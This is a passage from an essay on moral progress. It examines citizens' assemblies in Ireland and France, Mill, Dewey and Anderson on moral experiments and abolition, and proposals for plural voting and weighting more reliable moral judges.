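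Experts first brief the members on the facts and the law, advocates on each side make their case, and the members question both. People with direct experience of the issue also give evidence, which partly makes up for not including everyone affected. The members then talk in small groups, where a facilitator (in some recent experiments, an AI system) stops the most talkative from dominating. At the end they vote and send a report to the government or parliament.

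Most of this matches what Habermas, Longino and Kitcher ask for, but uptake is weak because a government can ignore the members' report, even though members have to respond to one another. The organisers also have a good deal of power, because they choose the experts and frame the question.

### Ireland and abortion

In 1983, Irish voters approved the Eighth Amendment to their constitution, which acknowledged the equal right to life of the unborn and the mother (quoted in Carolan 2017, *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*). In 2016, parliament asked a Citizens' Assembly to consider the amendment. Mary Laffoy, a Supreme Court judge, chaired the assembly's 99 randomly selected members (Irish Examiner, *Everything you need to know about the Citizens' Assembly recommendations on abortion*). Politicians could not be members.

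The members had some control over the process. *The Irish Citizens Assembly Addresses the Eighth Amendment*, by the campaign group Catholics for Choice, reports that Laffoy added a weekend of meetings because members were so interested and had so much to examine, including 300 written opinions. The Citizens' Assembly's *Transcript of Final Weekend* (2017) shows members commenting on the draft ballot papers and agreeing on changes to the wording before they voted.

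They voted in stages in April 2017. First, 87% opposed keeping the amendment as it stood, according to The Journal's *Citizens' Assembly recommends abortion to be allowed without restrictions*. Next, 56% preferred to replace or amend it rather than simply delete it. They then voted by 51 to 38 for a provision authorising parliament to legislate on abortion, according to The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion*. The Irish Times' *Assembly vote puts abortion issue back in politicians' hands* reports that in the final stage, on what the law should allow, 64% wanted abortion to be available without restriction as to reasons. Of these, 48% chose a limit of 12 weeks and 44% a limit of 22 weeks. The best-known recommendation, abortion on request up to 12 weeks, was therefore the exact preference of only about 31% of those voting, though 64% were willing to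 go at least that far.

A parliamentary committee then studied the report and concluded in December 2017 that the amendment should be removed (Houses of the Oireachtas, *Committee on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution publishes report*, 2017). The committee wanted repeal without replacement. But the government's bill followed the Assembly and replaced the amendment with new wording (Electoral Reform Society, *The Irish abortion referendum*). In May 2018, 66.4% of voters approved the change on a turnout of 64.1%. Donegal was the only one of 40 constituencies to vote No (RTÉ, *Referendum results at a glance*, 2018). Later that year, parliament legalised abortion on request up to 12 weeks of pregnancy.

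The Assembly clearly influenced parliament, which set up a committee to consider its report and put a version of its proposal to the voters. The newspapers had expected politicians to be less liberal than the Assembly, but the politicians ended up following it on the 12-week limit. Whether the Assembly changed voters' minds is much less clear. Its 64% vote was close to the country's 66.4%, though the two votes were on different questions. Voters may have followed the Assembly, or the same arguments may have persuaded both. Or most of the public may already have wanted change, and the Assembly let nervous politicians see this. If so, it had roughly the effect that the American Revolution had on antislavery, though the Revolution wasn't designed to have it.

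One success is also weak evidence of how often mini-publics succeed. Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study Citizens Assembly of Ireland* (2026) describes the Irish process as one of the most widely cited examples of deliberative democracy. People cite it partly because a decisive referendum followed. An assembly whose report was ignored by the government would be less famous.

### France and the end of life

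The path from citizens' deliberation to law was slower in France. The Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an official advisory body, organised a citizens' convention on the end of life that finished in April 2023. CESE's *Fin de vie* (2026) reports that the convention's 184 members worked for 27 days over nine sessions and heard more than sixty speakers, including doctors, patients, philosophers, lawyers and religious representatives. Of those voting, 75.6% supported active help to die. The final report made 67 proposals, many of them about palliative care and support for patients at home, and 92% voted to adopt it. Some members who opposed assisted dying must therefore have accepted the report, perhaps because it treated their side fairly. Their acceptance falls short of agreement, but it is useful in a country that has to keep debating the question.

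The convention's large majority did not carry over to parliament. The National Assembly passed the law on 15 July 2026 by 291 votes to 241, or 55%, as Robillard (2026) reports in *La loi sur l'aide à mourir est promulguée*. The upper house had rejected the bill a week earlier without debating its articles, as the Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative au droit à l'aide à mourir* (2026) records. A committee of the Sénat explained that no version could win a majority because senators had twice split three ways, between those who refused any change, those who wanted broad access and those who favoured a narrower compromise.

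Patients cannot use the law yet. *Loi n° 2026-794 du 18 août 2026* (2026), a summary by the Paris hospital group AP-HP, lists the conditions. Patients must be adults who are French citizens or settled residents and can make a free and informed choice. They must have a serious, incurable and life-threatening illness in an advanced or terminal phase. Their suffering must resist treatment, or be unbearable to them if they have refused or stopped treatment. Psychological suffering alone is not enough. They take the lethal substance themselves unless they are physically unable to. The Constitutional Council upheld the law but added, among other reservations, that a private institution may refuse to host the procedure if doing so plainly conflicts with its mission and other institutions nearby can meet the need.

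On 3 November the health minister, Stéphanie Rist, said the necessary decrees would appear in January 2027 and the law would apply from that month, according to Blick's *La loi française sur l'aide à mourir entrera en vigueur en janvier* (2026). By 2 December there was a draft decree setting out the procedure, according to Robillard's *Un projet de décret détaille la procédure d'aide à mourir* (2026). The president of the Jérôme Lejeune Foundation, an opponent, has promised to challenge the decrees in the administrative courts.

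CESE presents the law as the outcome of a democratic process in which the convention was central. CESE organised the convention and so is not a neutral judge, but its president, Claire Thoury, claims only that conventions set the terms of a debate and do not replace parliament. That fits the Irish case too, because in both countries a small group's view reached the nation through elected politicians, who could have stopped it.

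### Whether the majorities were right

About two-thirds of Irish voters voted to add the Eighth Amendment to the constitution in 1983, and about two-thirds voted to remove it in 2018. On the truth reading, at most one of these majorities was right. Supporters of mini-publics can say that the later vote followed a better discussion, but this favours the 2018 result only if better discussions tend to lead to better moral views. The Irish case cannot establish that. Controlled studies of deliberation are better suited to testing it.

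The reflection reading gives the Assembly's votes more weight. If members are a fair sample of the public, their opinions after several weekends of study are evidence of what the public would think after similar study. But with only 89 people voting, chance alone gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The 87% vote against the existing amendment and the 64% vote on reasons are still safely above half, but the 51 to 38 vote (57%) is compatible with anything from about 47% to 68% support in an equally well-informed public. People who give up their weekends to discuss abortion may also differ from those who decline. And a few weekends of study fall well short of full information and unlimited time.

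On the problem-solving reading, the change in Irish law eased a serious problem for women, many of whom had travelled abroad for abortions. Whether it also created a worse problem depends on the moral status of the fetus, which the two sides disputed from the start.

France will at least collect some evidence about how its decision turns out. According to AP-HP, the new law requires health professionals to record every step of each procedure, and a commission will use the records to check individual cases and evaluate the law. Good records may show whether relatives pressured patients. But the Catholic Church in France objects to the act itself, and the records will not resolve that objection.

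## The case for learning from moral experiments in practice

France's commission will study how assisted dying works only after parliament has decided to allow it. Pragmatists, who judge ideas by what happens when people act on them, think every moral view needs this kind of test. In their view, people can show by argument that a way of living is worth trying, but they find out whether it is good by living that way.

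### Mill's experiments of living

Mill extended his defence of free speech to conduct in the third chapter of *On Liberty*. He thought it useful to have "different experiments of living" as well as different opinions, because people make mistakes and most of their truths are half-truths. He argued that people should be free to act on their opinions at their own risk, provided they do not injure anyone else. For example, a couple who think marriage is a bad institution may live together without marrying, and their neighbours can see how well it works.

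Mill had been the subject of an experiment himself. His father raised him on the doctrines of Jeremy Bentham, who measured pleasures only by their quantity. At twenty Mill fell into a depression, and he recovered partly by reading Wordsworth. In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991), the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that lived experience can test a theory of the good, and that Bentham's hedonism fails because it cannot explain the difference between higher and lower pleasures. One man's depression is weak evidence, since overwork and a severe father might have caused it regardless of Bentham's doctrines.

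Mill's condition that people experiment at their own risk also excludes most moral disputes, which concern how people treat one another. For example, a headmaster who tries out a harsher punishment is experimenting on his pupils.

### Dewey on moral views as hypotheses

John Dewey (1859–1952), the American pragmatist, applied the idea to values of every kind. He held that a value judgment is a hypothesis that if people act in a certain way, certain consequences will follow and people will value them. "Try it, you'll like it" is how Anderson sums up the form of such a judgment in *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

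Inquiry begins when a habit stops working. Suppose that a school canes its pupils and truancy keeps rising. The teachers look for the cause and conclude that frightened children are staying away. They imagine several alternatives and what each would lead to, then replace the cane with detention and compare the results with what they expected. If truancy falls but detained pupils have to walk home in the dark, the teachers change the policy again. If truancy doesn't fall, they may reconsider what the problem was. Dewey thought that even well-confirmed judgments should stay provisional, because circumstances change and nobody knows how untried alternatives would have turned out.

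The standard objection is that this tests only means. Even if the trial shows that detention improves attendance, it cannot show that attendance is worth having. Dewey replied that people do not know how much an end is worth until they know what it takes to reach it and what it will lead to. For example, a walker with poor balance is on her way to a lake when she comes to a deep ditch that she can cross only on a narrow log. She decides that the lake is less attractive than she thought. A critic can answer that she has merely weighed the lake against her fear of falling, which she never questioned. Dewey accepted that every inquiry takes some values for granted, but thought people could examine those values on another occasion.

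That is a good reply when people will weigh an end against the bad effects of pursuing it. It is weaker against someone who believes that bad behaviour deserves pain whatever the consequences. Dewey denied that anyone could sensibly judge values apart from their consequences, but this is what the two sides disagree about.

Dewey's view fits the problem-solving reading of "better view" most closely. Welchman (2010) explains in *Dewey's moral philosophy* that Dewey believed value judgments could be true or false in a pragmatic sense without any specifically moral facts. A realist could still use Dewey's tests, but would have to add that what people value after long experience is a sign of what is really good.

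### Why argument did not correct the slaveowners

Anderson applied Dewey's ideas to British abolition in a 2014 lecture, *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress*. She opened with John Newton, the slave-ship captain who later wrote "Amazing Grace". The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* says that Newton was deeply religious and had no scruples about the trade while he worked in it. He looked back on it with horror only after a movement had begun to challenge it.

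Anderson's explanation is that powerful people confuse their own interests with what is right. They can impose rules on people who have little choice but to comply, and then mistake that compliance for agreement. They also hear little criticism that they have to take seriously. In Examining Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she points out that slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that their slaves were happier and better treated than northern wage workers, and that many slaveholders believed it.

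Arguments from consistency did little to dislodge such beliefs. *Moral Teleology* (Sauer, 2023) retells some of the exchanges that Anderson studied. When abolitionists objected to chains, defenders of slavery replied that armies used them too. They answered complaints about slaves' dependence by citing the position of women, and complaints about beatings by citing the treatment of children. They could always find another accepted practice to cite because so much of society was coercive. Anderson estimates that about 95% of the world's people then worked under some kind of compulsion, including serfdom, debt bondage and indenture.

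Criticism of slavery also prompted better defences of it. Ryrie (2015) observes in *How We Learned that Slavery is Wrong* that as some Protestants attacked slavery more forcefully, others defended it more idealistically. We would expect this from Williams's account of the market for rationalisations.

Even slavery's opponents reasoned badly when enslaved people had no part in the discussion. The French philosopher Condorcet wanted women to have equal rights immediately, but he proposed keeping most slaves in bondage for decades to prevent economic collapse and protect their owners' fortunes. Anderson thinks only bias can explain the difference. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign against the slave trade in Parliament, shared some of that bias. According to the Acton Institute's *Heroes and Monsters*, he wrote in 1807, the year Parliament abolished the trade, that slavery itself should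 continue for a while.

### Protest as moral evidence

Anderson believes that contention corrects this bias better than argument alone. She uses "contention" to mean practices in which people complain about a rule, demand a change and disrupt life under it, from petitions and boycotts to strikes, riots and war. British abolitionists collected petitions and refused to buy slave-grown sugar. Enslaved people broke tools, left plantations without permission and ran away. Many thousands of them rebelled in Jamaica at the end of 1831. The authorities executed several hundred, and white mobs then attacked the missionaries they blamed for the revolt. These reprisals helped push Parliament into abolishing slavery in 1833.

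Anderson treats protest as evidence, as well as a way to put pressure on the powerful. As a contractualist, she thinks right and wrong depend on principles that everyone could accept together. If hundreds of thousands of people refuse to live by a rule, even when they are punished for it, this is strong evidence that they cannot accept it. She borrows the sociologist Charles Tilly's list of what a successful movement has to display: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Large numbers show that the objection is common, and commitment shows that it is serious, since people rarely risk prison over a mild preference.

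But bad causes can display most of these qualities too. After the US Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, white southerners resisted in large numbers and with great commitment. Anderson could reply that their protests added no missing information, because the people who ran the South already knew what white southerners wanted. Contention corrects bias when it comes from people the powerful have been able to ignore. This seems right about the South, but applying it requires people to agree on who is powerful, and both sides of a moral dispute often claim to be the ones nobody hears.

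Animals, small children and future people cannot protest. *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that if only mass resistance could improve a group's treatment, the treatment of these groups could never have improved, yet many countries have laws on animal welfare, child welfare and the environment. These laws show that people sometimes extend protection after thinking about a group that cannot demand it, but not that thinking reliably leads them to do so. Anyone who doubts that farm animals have much protection will think their case fits Anderson's view better than her critic's.

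### What emancipation showed

Defenders of slavery predicted that freed people would work only enough to feed themselves, and that the economy would suffer badly. They based this prediction on a belief that Black people were naturally lazy and cared little for comforts beyond subsistence. Many abolitionists predicted that free workers would produce sugar at least as cheaply as slaves, and they could cite Adam Smith, who thought free labour cost less in the end.

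In *Democratic Experiments*, Fuerstein reports Anderson's conclusion that emancipation proved the defenders of slavery wrong. Wages alone were enough to make people work, and an industrialising economy depended less on plantation labour than the defenders had feared. Habits that whites had attributed to race proved to be effects of slavery, which also undermined the belief about racial character. Sauer adds that comparisons between slaves producing sugar in Cuba and free workers producing it in Jamaica helped convince sceptics that free labour was feasible.

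The economic record is less favourable to the abolitionists than this suggests. RealClearBooks' *On the British Slave Trade, Abolitionism, and Amnesia* (2019) reports that many freed people in the British West Indies left the estates to farm their own land, that the estates became less productive and profitable, and that free labour cost more and was less reliable than slave labour. Meanwhile, Cuba kept slavery and expanded its sugar industry. People who had supported emancipation because they expected it to make sugar cheaper had reason to be disappointed.

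But the planters were wrong about something more important, because the people who left the estates were still working, only for themselves. On Barbados, where there was little spare land, most stayed on the plantations and sugar production held up. The contrast suggests that output depended on whether people had an alternative to the plantation, rather than on whether they were willing to work. A Jamaican planter could still take a man growing yams on a hillside as proof of idleness, so the results showed little until someone asked the people who had left why they did.

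This is why Anderson wants everyone affected to help set up and interpret moral experiments. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014), she compares Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, and finds that freed people's disputes over the terms of work shaped what whites understood freedom to mean. In all three cases, freed people gained more freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments from principle would have given them. The British Act of 1833, for example, required most former slaves to work without pay for their old masters as "apprentices" for up to six years. Resistance in the colonies and a new campaign in Britain ended this in 1838, two years early.

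Michael Fuerstein thinks that living under a new arrangement both tests predictions about it and changes the people who judge it. Under slavery, whites mostly met Black people in degrading relationships, which made it easy to dismiss what Black people wanted. While the law denied marriage to gay Americans, other Americans had few chances to know same-sex couples as neighbours or fellow parents. Discussion tends to be too conservative in such cases, because the existing institution has shaped the feelings people bring to the discussion. Fuerstein uses this to explain why action often comes before agreement, as it did with American school desegregation and equal opportunity for women at work.

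If he is right that living under an institution shapes how people judge it, people will also come to approve of bad institutions they have grown used to. A designer therefore needs feedback that familiarity alone cannot produce.

### What can serve as feedback

Failed predictions are the easiest evidence to check. Sauer quotes a list by Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell of disasters that conservatives expected but that never happened, such as damage to the institution of marriage from same-sex weddings and severe psychological harm from in vitro fertilisation. Such failures remove a reason for a moral view, but often don't refute the view itself. For example, someone can oppose in vitro fertilisation because clinics discard embryos, without predicting any psychological harm. Predictions are also often too vague to be proved wrong. If someone says that a reform will weaken the social fabric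 but gives no date or measure, almost any later trouble will seem to confirm it.

Complaints can reveal harms that nobody predicted. But people who lose an unfair advantage also complain, and they are usually better placed to make themselves heard. When Britain abolished slavery, it paid £20 million in compensation, all of it to the slaveowners. Silence is not a reliable sign that all is well either, because the people with the worst complaints may be afraid to speak.

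Regret and endorsement carry more weight when they come from people who have tried both arrangements. Anderson points out that people often regret a decision once they live with the result, even if they deliberated carefully and had all the information they could want. If this happens with a house or a career, we should expect it to happen with a moral rule that people have only imagined living under. But few people try both arrangements, and those who do are seldom typical. Someone who is glad to have left a strict religious community may have been unhappy there for reasons that most members do not share.

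People also come to accept what they are used to, which is the most serious weakness. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster compared it to Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Dewey similarly described how customs shape desire. Small children will eat nearly anything, but they grow up to find some edible foods disgusting because their society forbids them. The women in Kitcher's example, who have learned to think that universities are not for them, may have adapted in the same way. Adaptation can make a bad arrangement look acceptable before a reform, or a bad reform look successful afterwards.

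Comparing people who have moved in opposite directions can partly correct for this. Suppose that people who have lived under both arrangements A and B would prefer B by an amount *m* if habit played no part, and that everyone adds a bonus *h* to whichever arrangement they live under now. Then people who moved from A to B will rate B higher by *m* + *h*, and people who moved from B to A will rate it higher by *m* − *h*. The average of these two differences is *m*. If the first group rates B three points higher and the second rates it one point higher, then *m* is 2 and *h* is 1. If the second group instead rates A three points higher, then *m* is zero and habit explains both groups' preferences. The calculation assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike and that habit is equally strong in both, which will rarely be exactly true.

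Migration provides a rough version of this comparison. Anderson observes that enslaved Americans kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not move south to become slaves. Most of the fugitives had known slavery since birth, so habit should have inclined them to stay, and they risked whipping or death by leaving. This is strong evidence against the claim that slaves were better off than free workers.

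Most migration is much harder to interpret. People move for wages, safety or family, and a rich country can attract workers even if it treats them badly. The poorest and most closely guarded people cannot move at all. Migration also provides no evidence about whether a society's way of life harms outsiders. A country might attract millions of contented immigrants and still treat animals wrongly.

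### Experimenting under injustice

People learned a good deal from abolition, but nobody designed it as an experiment. Barrett and Buchanan (2023), in *Social experimentation in an unjust world*, consider whether societies should experiment deliberately. They argue that experiments can reduce uncertainty about how to reach valuable goals and about which goals are worth pursuing. They also identify four ways experiments can go wrong, and argue that certain injustices make all four worse.

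An experiment may fail to produce relevant information. In the British colonies, for instance, planters kept most of the accounts, so it was easier to learn what had happened to sugar exports than to the lives of freed people. A society may also never try the most informative experiments, because the people who decide what to try have an interest in avoiding them. A colonial assembly of planters was unlikely to try giving the estates to the people who worked them.

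Those in power may ignore even good information or explain it away. Experiments also carry risks, which an unjust society is likely to place on people who cannot refuse. Barrett and Buchanan conclude that under severe injustice, experimentation might even set a society back. They recommend expecting less from it and reducing the injustices that make it unreliable, rather than giving it up.

A society can follow this advice without first knowing everything that is unjust, which the experiments are meant to help it learn. It can start with injustices that would spoil any inquiry, such as punishing witnesses or letting an interested party keep the only records. People who disagree about justice in other respects can agree that these practices make the results less trustworthy.

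### Three objections to moral experiments

Experiments can harm their subjects, and calling a policy a trial does not excuse the harm. The West Indian apprentices did not consent to several more years of unpaid work. Defenders of experimentation can answer that people do not choose existing arrangements either, and that perhaps nobody is tracking the harm those arrangements do. This is a good answer when the existing arrangement is plainly harmful. When people live tolerably well, reformers need a stronger case, because they are exchanging known faults for unknown ones.

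Moral experiments are also confounded, because other changes happen at the same time and could explain the results. From 1846 Britain gradually removed the tariffs that had protected its colonies' sugar from cheaper slave-grown sugar, so the later effects of emancipation are hard to separate from those of free trade, and no one can rerun abolition to check. 80,000 Hours points out, in its introduction to a podcast interview with Brown, that a lasting campaign against slavery began only once in history. One case is a small sample from which to draw Anderson's conclusion that contention corrects moral error better than argument.

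The deepest objection is that people need moral standards to interpret the results. According to Pennington (2024), the philosopher G. A. Cohen held that what works has no bearing on what is just. Pennington replies that the two are inseparable in practice, because a rule for sharing pies affects whether anyone will want to bake, and so whether there are any pies to share. Cohen could accept this and still say that bakers who refuse to bake under a just rule are behaving unjustly. No trial of the rule would settle that dispute, but a legislature would still need to know whether people would bake under it.

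In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) proposes judging the process that produced a moral change, without first deciding whether the new view is right. If people changed their minds because they had removed a bias or learned from a trial, that is a reason to think the change is an improvement. Anderson compares this with blinding in medical trials, which makes a result more reliable without guaranteeing that it is true. The comparison works well for financial interest, which everyone recognises as a source of bias, but less well for disputed cases such as religious conviction, which one side regards as a bias and the other as moral knowledge.

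### Designing better trials

In *Social Reform in a Complex World*, Barrett (2020) argues that societies are too complicated for anyone to plan the route to an ideal. He proposes instead to improve their ability to try many promising solutions, keep those that succeed, drop those that fail and learn from both. Four features would help them do this, and each addresses some of the problems above.

Local variation lets people compare the results of different policies. If every district bans caning in the same year, nobody can tell whether a later change in behaviour came from the ban or from something else. If half of them ban it first, the other districts show what would have happened without the ban, but pupils there go on being hit. The stronger the evidence that a practice is gravely wrong, the harder it is to justify keeping part of a country as a control group. For example, nobody should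 have wanted slavery to continue in Jamaica to make the comparison with Antigua cleaner.

Exit rights protect the people in a moral experiment and also produce information, because when people are free to leave, their staying is some evidence in the experiment's favor. They need a realistic chance of leaving, with somewhere to go and enough money to get there. The American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 worked against exit by requiring officials in free states to help return people who had escaped. But exit rights do little for children or for anyone whose family will not leave, and they can weaken protest at home if the most dissatisfied people leave first.

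Sunset clauses make a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In 1965 the British Parliament suspended the death penalty for murder until July 1970, after which hanging would return unless both Houses voted otherwise. They voted in December 1969 to make abolition permanent. The deadline let doubtful members support a trial without committing to permanent abolition, and it obliged Parliament to reconsider the question. Sunset clauses are less suitable when people need to rely on the new law. For example, a couple who marry under a five-year trial of same-sex marriage need to know that they will still be married after the trial ends.

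Honest records matter most when one side would like to forget the result. Before a trial begins, supporters and opponents should write down what they expect to happen, by when, and what would change their minds. Someone independent of both sides should then collect the evidence, including testimony from the people who live under the new rule, and publish it even if the trial fails. If Parliament had required this when it passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833, planters who predicted that freed people would not work would have had to say in advance whether a man growing yams on his own land counted as working.

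## The case for giving more weight to better judges

If both sides of a moral dispute write down their predictions before a trial, anyone can count afterwards how many each side got right. Some philosophers would go further and give more influence to people whose moral judgment is more reliable. Plato wanted philosophers to rule for roughly this reason. David Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), called such arrangements "epistocracy", or rule by those who know. The best-known moderate version comes from Mill, who wanted everyone to be free to speak but some people to have more votes than others.

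### Mill's plural voting

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill argued that people who share an interest in a matter should all have a voice in it, but not an equal one. When two of them disagree, at least one has to give way, and he thought it less unjust for the worse judgment to yield to the better. Extra votes for better judges achieve this without silencing anyone. Mill wanted to deny the vote to some people, including those who could not read or do arithmetic, but he also pressed for giving it to women and the working class (Turner 2024, *What justifies electoral voice?*).

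Mill admitted that nobody can establish which of two individuals is wiser, but he thought large groups could be roughly compared. He would have preferred a national examination. Without one, he proposed to go by occupation, because he thought a foreman was generally more intelligent than a labourer, and a banker more than a shopkeeper. Graduates, members of the professions, and anyone who had done one of the more demanding jobs for perhaps three years could have two or more votes. He rejected wealth as a test because people often become rich by accident, and he insisted that even the poorest person should be able to earn extra votes by passing a voluntary examination.

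Mill also held that the people with extra votes must never be able to outvote everyone else, or they would pass laws in their own interest. Ideally, each class would be "strong enough to make reason prevail, but not strong enough to prevail against reason". Many scholars think Mill meant plural voting to be temporary, but *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) disputes this, and Mill did call equal voting wrong in principle. Britain had a limited form of plural voting until 1948, when Parliament abolished the separate constituencies in which graduates could cast a second vote.

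Mill thought both virtue and intelligence deserved extra weight, but the tests he proposed measure only intelligence. In 1780, Liverpool's merchants would have qualified for extra votes under those tests, even though many of them traded in slaves.

### A right to competent voters

Jason Brennan's *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011) starts from the harm that bad voters do. He imagines juries that ignore the evidence, rely on conspiracy theories, or convict a man for being a Muslim. He argues that nobody should have to go to prison on such a jury's verdict, even if it happens to be correct. Voters also impose momentous decisions on people who cannot refuse them, so Brennan concludes that citizens have a right to a competent electorate. One way to secure it would be an exam, similar to a driving test, on basic social science and the candidates.

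Brennan's argument is persuasive about juries, but the examination would catch only some of the failings he describes. He says voters must be morally reasonable as well as knowledgeable, but a well-informed bigot would pass. It is much harder to test for moral reasonableness than for knowledge.

### How much more weight

Suppose we did know how reliable each person was. Thomas Mulligan's *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century* shows how to use this knowledge with the example of a patient who must choose between two treatments, only one of which will save him. He consults four junior doctors, who are each right 60% of the time, and a specialist, who is right 75% of the time. If he follows the majority, he has a 73.4% chance of choosing correctly. He does better, at 75%, if he follows the specialist alone, and best, at 76.3%, if he follows her unless all four junior doctors disagree with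 her.

This rule follows from a general formula. If people judge independently and a person is right with probability p, their vote should have a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). Each junior doctor gets 0.41 and the specialist gets 1.10, so the specialist and one junior doctor outweigh the other three, but all four junior doctors together outweigh the specialist. Someone who is right half the time gets no weight, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because their opinion is evidence for the opposite conclusion.

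In medicine, patients recover or die, so hospitals can learn how reliable their doctors are. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, showed how a group can learn this as it goes along. Every source of advice starts with a weight of one. On each yes-or-no question, the group adopts the answer with more weight behind it, and afterwards it finds out the correct answer. Each source that was wrong then loses a fixed share of its weight. (In the basic version, sources lose weight only when the group as a whole was wrong, but the authors' guarantees cover both versions.)

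Suppose two moral views each start with a weight of 1, and each wrong answer halves a view's weight. Over ten questions, one view is wrong three times and ends with a weight of 1/8, while the other is wrong five times and ends with 1/32. The better view then has four times the weight of the other, or 80% of the total. If both keep being wrong at the same rates, the better view's share will be 94% after twenty questions and 99.6% after forty.

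The rule also limits how often the group errs. Whenever the group errs, sources with at least half of the total weight are wrong, so halving their weights reduces the total by at least a quarter. If there are n sources and the group has erred M times, the total is at most n × (3/4)^M. A source that has erred m times has a weight of (1/2)^m, which cannot be more than the total, so M is at most about 2.41 × (m + log₂ n). For example, if the best of eight sources errs three times, the group errs at most 14 times, however many questions it faces.

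Without correct answers to check against, nobody can record an error, so under the rule two views that start with equal weight will still have equal weight after ten thousand questions. The result is worse if each side supplies its own answers. After ten questions on which they disagree, each side will count no mistakes of its own and ten of its opponent's, and will conclude that it deserves 1,024 times as much weight.

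### Substitutes for an answer key

A designer who wants to use weights in ethics therefore needs some other sign of error, such as inconsistency. A tester could present the same dilemma twice, with the cases in a different order or the parties' roles reversed. If someone gives different verdicts and cannot defend the difference, at least one verdict is wrong, whatever the truth about morality. This test would detect carelessness and favouritism, but a consistent fanatic would pass it. Defenders of slavery, for example, made their views more consistent but no better when they answered complaints about chains by pointing out that armies used them too.

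Accuracy on related factual questions is easier to check. Planters who predicted that freed people would not work would rightly have lost influence under such a test. The test would also help with the false factual beliefs that worry Buchanan. But someone can be right about every effect of the death penalty without knowing whether murderers deserve to die, so the weight people earn on factual questions should count only on the factual part of a moral dispute.

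On the reflection reading of "better view", a natural test of a judge is how well they predict what people will think after long reflection. A city could list fifty moral questions, invite predictions on all of them, and then choose one at random for a citizens' panel to study for a year. Suppose Ann predicts that 70% of the panel will condemn caning, Ben predicts 40%, and 65% do. Ann's squared error is 0.0025 and Ben's is 0.0625. Over many panels, the city would learn who predicts well and could give those people's predictions more weight on questions that no panel has studied.

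This measures how well people predict one panel after one year of study. If the panel members share the prejudices of their time, the people who know those prejudices best will make the best predictions. Waiting longer would give the panel more time to think, but an American who predicted in 1958 that most people would come to approve of interracial marriage would have waited decades for the credit. Panel members might also hear the predictions and be swayed by them, as people in the experiment by Chen and colleagues changed their judgments after seeing other people's verdicts.

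In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) proposed a scoring rule for questions whose answers nobody can check. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The rule gives high scores to answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of parents say caning is wrong, but parents typically predict 15%. Using base-two logarithms, the parents who say it is wrong score log(30/15), which is 1, and those who say it is acceptable score log(70/85), or about −0.3. Accurate predictions earn a separate score.

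The rule rewards honesty because people who hold an opinion tend to give higher estimates of how many others share it, as the blog post *Bayesian lie detectors* (2004) explains. A parent who thinks caning is wrong will therefore expect other parents to underestimate how common this opinion is, so she will expect to score best by admitting to it, even if she believes she is in a minority. The proof assumes that the group is very large and that its members all start from the same background beliefs. The second assumption is doubtful when two moral camps have quite different ideas about each other.

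Honest answers are valuable where dissenters are afraid to speak, but bigots can answer honestly too. A later version of the method tries to identify correct answers. Suppose that 60% of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but that people predict, on average, that 75% will say so. The method picks "no", which is more popular than predicted because those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others will get it wrong. According to MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum*, researchers have applied Prelec's approach to chess, medical diagnosis, political forecasting and judgments about art. In most of these fields, someone can eventually find out whether the method picked the right answer, but nobody can in ethics. The pattern in the Philadelphia example is also weaker evidence in ethics, because the members of almost any small sect, right or wrong, know that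 most people disagree with them, just as early opponents of slavery did.

The last substitute is agreement among voters. Mulligan recommends a procedure called Q, which estimates voters' reliability by comparing their voting records. It first gives each voter a provisional reliability, such as 60%, and uses the votes to work out which option was probably correct in each past election. It then re-estimates each voter's reliability from those results, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. In Mulligan's simulation of eleven elections with seven voters of very different ability, simple majority voting chooses correctly in six elections, while voting weighted by Q does so in all eleven.

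In this simulation, the most reliable voter gets a weight of 4.60, more than the combined 2.92 of the three others with positive weights. Mill's limit would rule out giving one voter this much weight.

Q also assumes that a unanimous vote is more likely to be right than wrong, which is hard to accept in ethics. It needs this assumption because we cannot tell from voting records alone whether a group that usually agrees is usually right or usually wrong. If we swapped the correct and incorrect option in every election, and turned every voter who is right 90% of the time into one who is right 10% of the time, the records would be exactly as probable as before. Mulligan, who makes the assumption, thinks politics would be hopeless if it were false. But in 1958, Q would have counted against the few Americans who approved of interracial marriage. If they had also dissented on enough similar questions,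 Q would have given them negative weights and treated their support for a reform as a reason to reject it.

People may agree only because they had the same upbringing. Mulligan excludes voters who have been brainwashed because their votes are not independent, but people who trust the same parents, teachers and newspapers are not fully independent either. He says he has no idea whether plural voting would produce better results in practice.

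### Are there moral experts?

Some people may judge moral questions better than others, even without an answer key to check them against. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who contributed to Quillette's *Is Moral Expertise Possible?* (2022), holds that people differ in moral expertise and that the differences matter. Cholbi (2018) says in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* that an expert is someone whose word others ought to trust. Nearly everyone knows there is something wrong with lying and breaking promises, so a moral expert must know much more than that. Cholbi argues that this includes the correct moral theory. If so, people who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true will also disagree about who the experts are.

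Following the philosopher Julia Driver, Cholbi distinguishes between people who judge moral questions well, people who behave well, and people who understand the nature of morality. A person can have one of these abilities without the others, just as a grammarian may write bad poetry. Professional ethicists should at least be good at analysis, so researchers have tested whether they also judge and behave better than other people.

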